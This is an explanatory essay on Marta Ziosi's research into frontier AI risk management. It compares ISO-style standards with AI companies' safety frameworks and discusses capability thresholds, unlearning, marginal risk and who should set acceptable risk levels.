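Ziosi stayed in Oxford after the drafting of the Code. In August 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative still listed her as Lead of AI Best Practices and a postdoctoral researcher working on standards for frontier AI. In her main publications from these years, she and her co-authors ask whether the risk management methods of older industries can work for frontier AI and who should write the rules.

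### The five steps of risk management

Standards divide risk management into slightly different steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses five: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

During planning, the company decides what the pump is for, who will use it and how much risk is acceptable. It writes down the acceptable level as risk criteria, which it will use to judge how significant a risk is and whether to accept it. One criterion might be that the pump causes a fatal overdose no more than once in ten million uses. During identification, the company looks for what could go wrong, such as a nurse typing 50 instead of 5.0. During analysis, it estimates how likely that error is and how serious the harm could be. Suppose it estimates one death per million uses. During evaluation, it compares this estimate with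 the criterion and finds that the risk is ten times too high.

The company then has to reduce the risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards, ranks the ways to do this. Safe design comes first, such as a reservoir too small to hold a fatal dose. Guards such as an alarm come second because they can fail, and warnings in the manual come last because people may not follow them. The company repeats the analysis after each change until the risk meets the criterion.

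Nearly all of this is harder for frontier AI. Developers cannot list every use of a general-purpose model, and they have few past accidents to learn from. Safe design is also less dependable. Developers can filter dangerous material out of training data, but early evidence suggests this works better for advanced scientific knowledge than for simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

### Can standards keep up?

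Ziosi first examined the limits of standards through fairness, her earlier research subject. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), she and Huw Roberts, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, ask what international standards bodies can usefully do about a technology that researchers do not yet agree how to test. They interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for competing organisations, and used bias in language models as their case study. The subject and timing suggest that the paper came out of Ziosi's ISO-funded project on fairness standards.

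One of the main complaints was that standards take too long to develop. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and its drafters have to reach a consensus, which is difficult because researchers agree less about fairness in chatbots than in single-purpose programs. ISO has faster procedures, but they involve less scrutiny and could make it easier for companies to get their own rules approved.

Fairness also depends on values and laws that differ between countries. Under the "four-fifths rule" used in the United States, an employer that hires 50 percent of male applicants may be discriminating if it hires fewer than 40 percent of female applicants. One interviewee said that a standard following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK.

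Participation was also uneven. One interviewee contrasted people paid by large technology companies to work 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Some companies place experts on several national committees, which increases their influence because each country has one vote. OpenAI was largely absent. Efforts to include more people slowed the work further because newcomers reopened nearly settled questions.

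Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards bodies should keep to well-established, or "trailing-edge", matters such as how a company organises its risk management. Faster organisations, including AI safety institutes and industry consortia, should handle "leading-edge" matters such as methods for testing the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi decided against having newer organisations replace the standards bodies altogether, which is what happened with the internet. Internet companies needed common standards for their networks to connect at all, but AI companies can sell their products without agreeing on safety, so they need more outside pressure.

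Their own interviews suggest a weakness in this plan. If large companies already have too much influence over standards bodies, they may have even more over industry consortia, which work more closely with those companies. Safety institutes are a better candidate, but their ties to the standards bodies appeared weak. The paper also covers only one issue and is not presented as representative of all of AI.

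### Company frameworks compared with standards

By 2025, AI companies had themselves written many of the most specific rules for frontier AI. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a 2025 memo by Ziosi, Gealy and 21 colleagues, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and its application to AI, ISO/IEC 23894. It also draws on Guide 51 and on ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The memo covers these five companies because their frameworks were among the most established.

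They found the frameworks better at specifying when a company should act. Meta links its risk thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, which saves effort. Some companies invite outsiders to try to break their safeguards, a practice that risk management standards rarely mention. General standards such as ISO 31000 also do not explicitly cover the reporting of serious incidents.

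Standards are better than the frameworks at making a company explain its decisions. Under ISO 31000, a company should search widely for risks and consider the limits of its knowledge, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. ISO 14971 allows a manufacturer to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device, but only after examining how the differences could affect safety. Meta also looks at comparable models when choosing its tests, but it is unclear whether it examines the differences as carefully. Standards also give top management final responsibility for risk management and require enough resources for it, which most frameworks leave vague or do not mention.

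Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards for frontier AI combine these strengths. They say a company should define what it means by risk, decide in advance how it will respond to each result, set clear triggers for bringing in outside experts, and evaluate risk before and after adding safeguards. Their most demanding recommendation is to link every threshold explicitly to the severity and likelihood of harm.

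### What a capability threshold leaves out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that the threshold is reached when a "generational" improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace continues for several months.

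This is unusually precise, and OpenAI could check whether it had happened, but it measures the speed of research, not harm. To turn it into a risk criterion, OpenAI would have to describe what could go wrong, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and what likelihood it would refuse to accept. OpenAI has done part of this by defining severe harm in its framework as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But Stelling and colleagues found it unclear what probability of such harm OpenAI would tolerate.

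US aviation requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. An AI company could likewise decide that the chance of its automated research causing severe harm must stay below, for example, one in a million per year. It would then need an argument connecting a fivefold speed-up to that number. The argument would depend on facts outside the speed-up threshold, such as who can use the model and how closely the company monitors it, so two companies that cross the same threshold could face very different risks.

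Capability thresholds can reasonably be defended because there is no long record of accidents from automated AI research. Any probability would therefore rest mostly on expert judgement, and a precise number could give false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues give the same warning about numerical risk scores in *Open Problems*. Still, a company could publish a rough range of probabilities with its reasoning, which would give outsiders something specific to dispute.

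Companies have revised their frameworks since the comparison. When the memo appeared on 9 October 2025, the version of Google DeepMind's framework it used, 2.0, was already out of date. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists a version 3.0 from 22 September. Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

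In May, OpenAI (2026) added a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit Californian law and the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The new document has separate sections on identifying risks, analysing them and determining whether they are acceptable, so its structure is closer to that of a standard.

The older capability thresholds remain in use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. A company can apply a capability threshold this quickly partly because it does not first have to estimate the probability of an attack.

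### Open problems

In February 2026 Ziosi and 28 co-authors published *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, which uses the five steps above. For each step they reviewed the literature, described current practice and listed the unresolved questions. They also named who is best placed to work on each question, such as developers, regulators or standards bodies. They sorted the resulting 39 problems into three types. Nearly half involve a conflict between frontier AI and established risk management. The others reflect either a lack of scientific consensus or poor implementation of agreed methods.

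Researchers have not reached a consensus on how to permanently remove knowledge from a model. Developers can use "machine unlearning" to suppress dangerous knowledge after training. This works in most situations, but determined users can recover the knowledge through prompting or further training. A company that relies on unlearning may therefore decide to release a model based on a safeguard that does not last.

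Traditional risk management combines separate risks into an overall judgement, and sometimes accepts one risk if the organisation has reduced another by at least as much. It is hard to see how this would work for a model that might both help criminals attack banks and discriminate against job applicants, since the first harm has a cost in money while the second concerns people's rights. Ziosi and colleagues list discrimination among the risks that are difficult to estimate clearly, even in qualitative terms. They also note that capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal. Discrimination, the subject of Ziosi's doctorate, therefore remains part of her work on frontier AI, though mainly as an example of a risk that standard methods handle badly.

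The paper's examples of poor implementation include how companies use marginal risk, the amount of risk that a model adds to some baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 1 percent before AI and rose to 3 percent when one company released a capable model. A second company with an equally capable model could report that its model adds no risk because its rival's is already available, even though the chance of an attack has tripled since before AI. If every company uses its latest rival's model as the baseline, the total risk can keep rising while each report shows little change. The paper treats this as an implementation problem, but it could equally count as a lack of consensus, since companies use different baselines partly because nobody has settled which one is right.

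The paper proposes no solutions, because its authors think the people directly involved are better placed to find them. To limit the scope, they left out activities that run through all five steps, such as monitoring, review and reporting, though they do discuss monitoring after release and incident reporting. They caution that a short list of problems in one area may mean that researchers understand that area poorly. According to a note on the first page, the authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the paper, so a single passage is weak evidence of what Ziosi thinks.

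Six people besides Ziosi worked on both the memo and *Open Problems*. Miro Plueckebaum and Patricia Paskov are at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, James Gealy is at SaferAI, Peter Slattery is at MIT FutureTech, and Koen Holtman is at the AI Standards Lab. Ranj Zuhdi was listed with a compliance company in 2025 and as an independent researcher in 2026. Robert Trager, who leads the Initiative, is the last-named author of *Open Problems*. *Open Problems* thanks Alexander Zacherl, who was vice-chair with Ziosi during the drafting of the Code.

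### The case against relying on company frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider cannot tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

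These scores call for some caution. The criteria come from a risk management framework that SaferAI's own staff had proposed, and the researchers call them "aspirational". SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. The study covers only what companies promise in one document, so a company with careful practices and a short framework would score badly. A company can also get credit for promises it does not keep. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a published summary of a model and its tests. SaferAI staff also co-wrote Ziosi's memo and *Open Problems*, so the agreement between these works is not independent confirmation.

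The comparison between companies is more persuasive. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. In many cases, a competitor has already made a stronger commitment, so the difficulty of the science cannot explain the gap.

### The case against relying on formal standards

Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 to version 3.4 in 14 months, less time than ISO needs to develop a single standard. ISO then reviews its standards only every five years. ISO standards are also abstract, so a company can follow ISO 31000 closely and still not know how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

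But a company that can revise its rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. People disagree about how bad this is. The research organisation GovAI argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary on Anthropic's February revision, that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company will not follow. Changes to these documents matter more now that lawmakers have begun to build on them. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their commitments but may also encourage them to make weaker ones.

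The two positions are closer than they appear, because Ziosi and her co-authors value the companies' practical innovations and do not want ISO to design tests for the newest models. The harder disagreement is over who decides how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit on catastrophic failures. The 2025 memo recommends that companies justify their risk criteria, but not that a regulator set them. A company could satisfy a standard that followed this advice with a lenient criterion and a well-written explanation, as it could under the Code.

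Eder and colleagues, including Ziosi and Trager, argue that open debate in the wider expert community, not just existing company practice, should establish the "state of the art" that the Code requires. They want the EU's AI Office to make formal assessments with the help of its Scientific Panel. To qualify, a measure would have to be technically feasible, worth its burden and open to independent checking. This would make it harder for a company to defend a weak test on the grounds that its competitors use it too.
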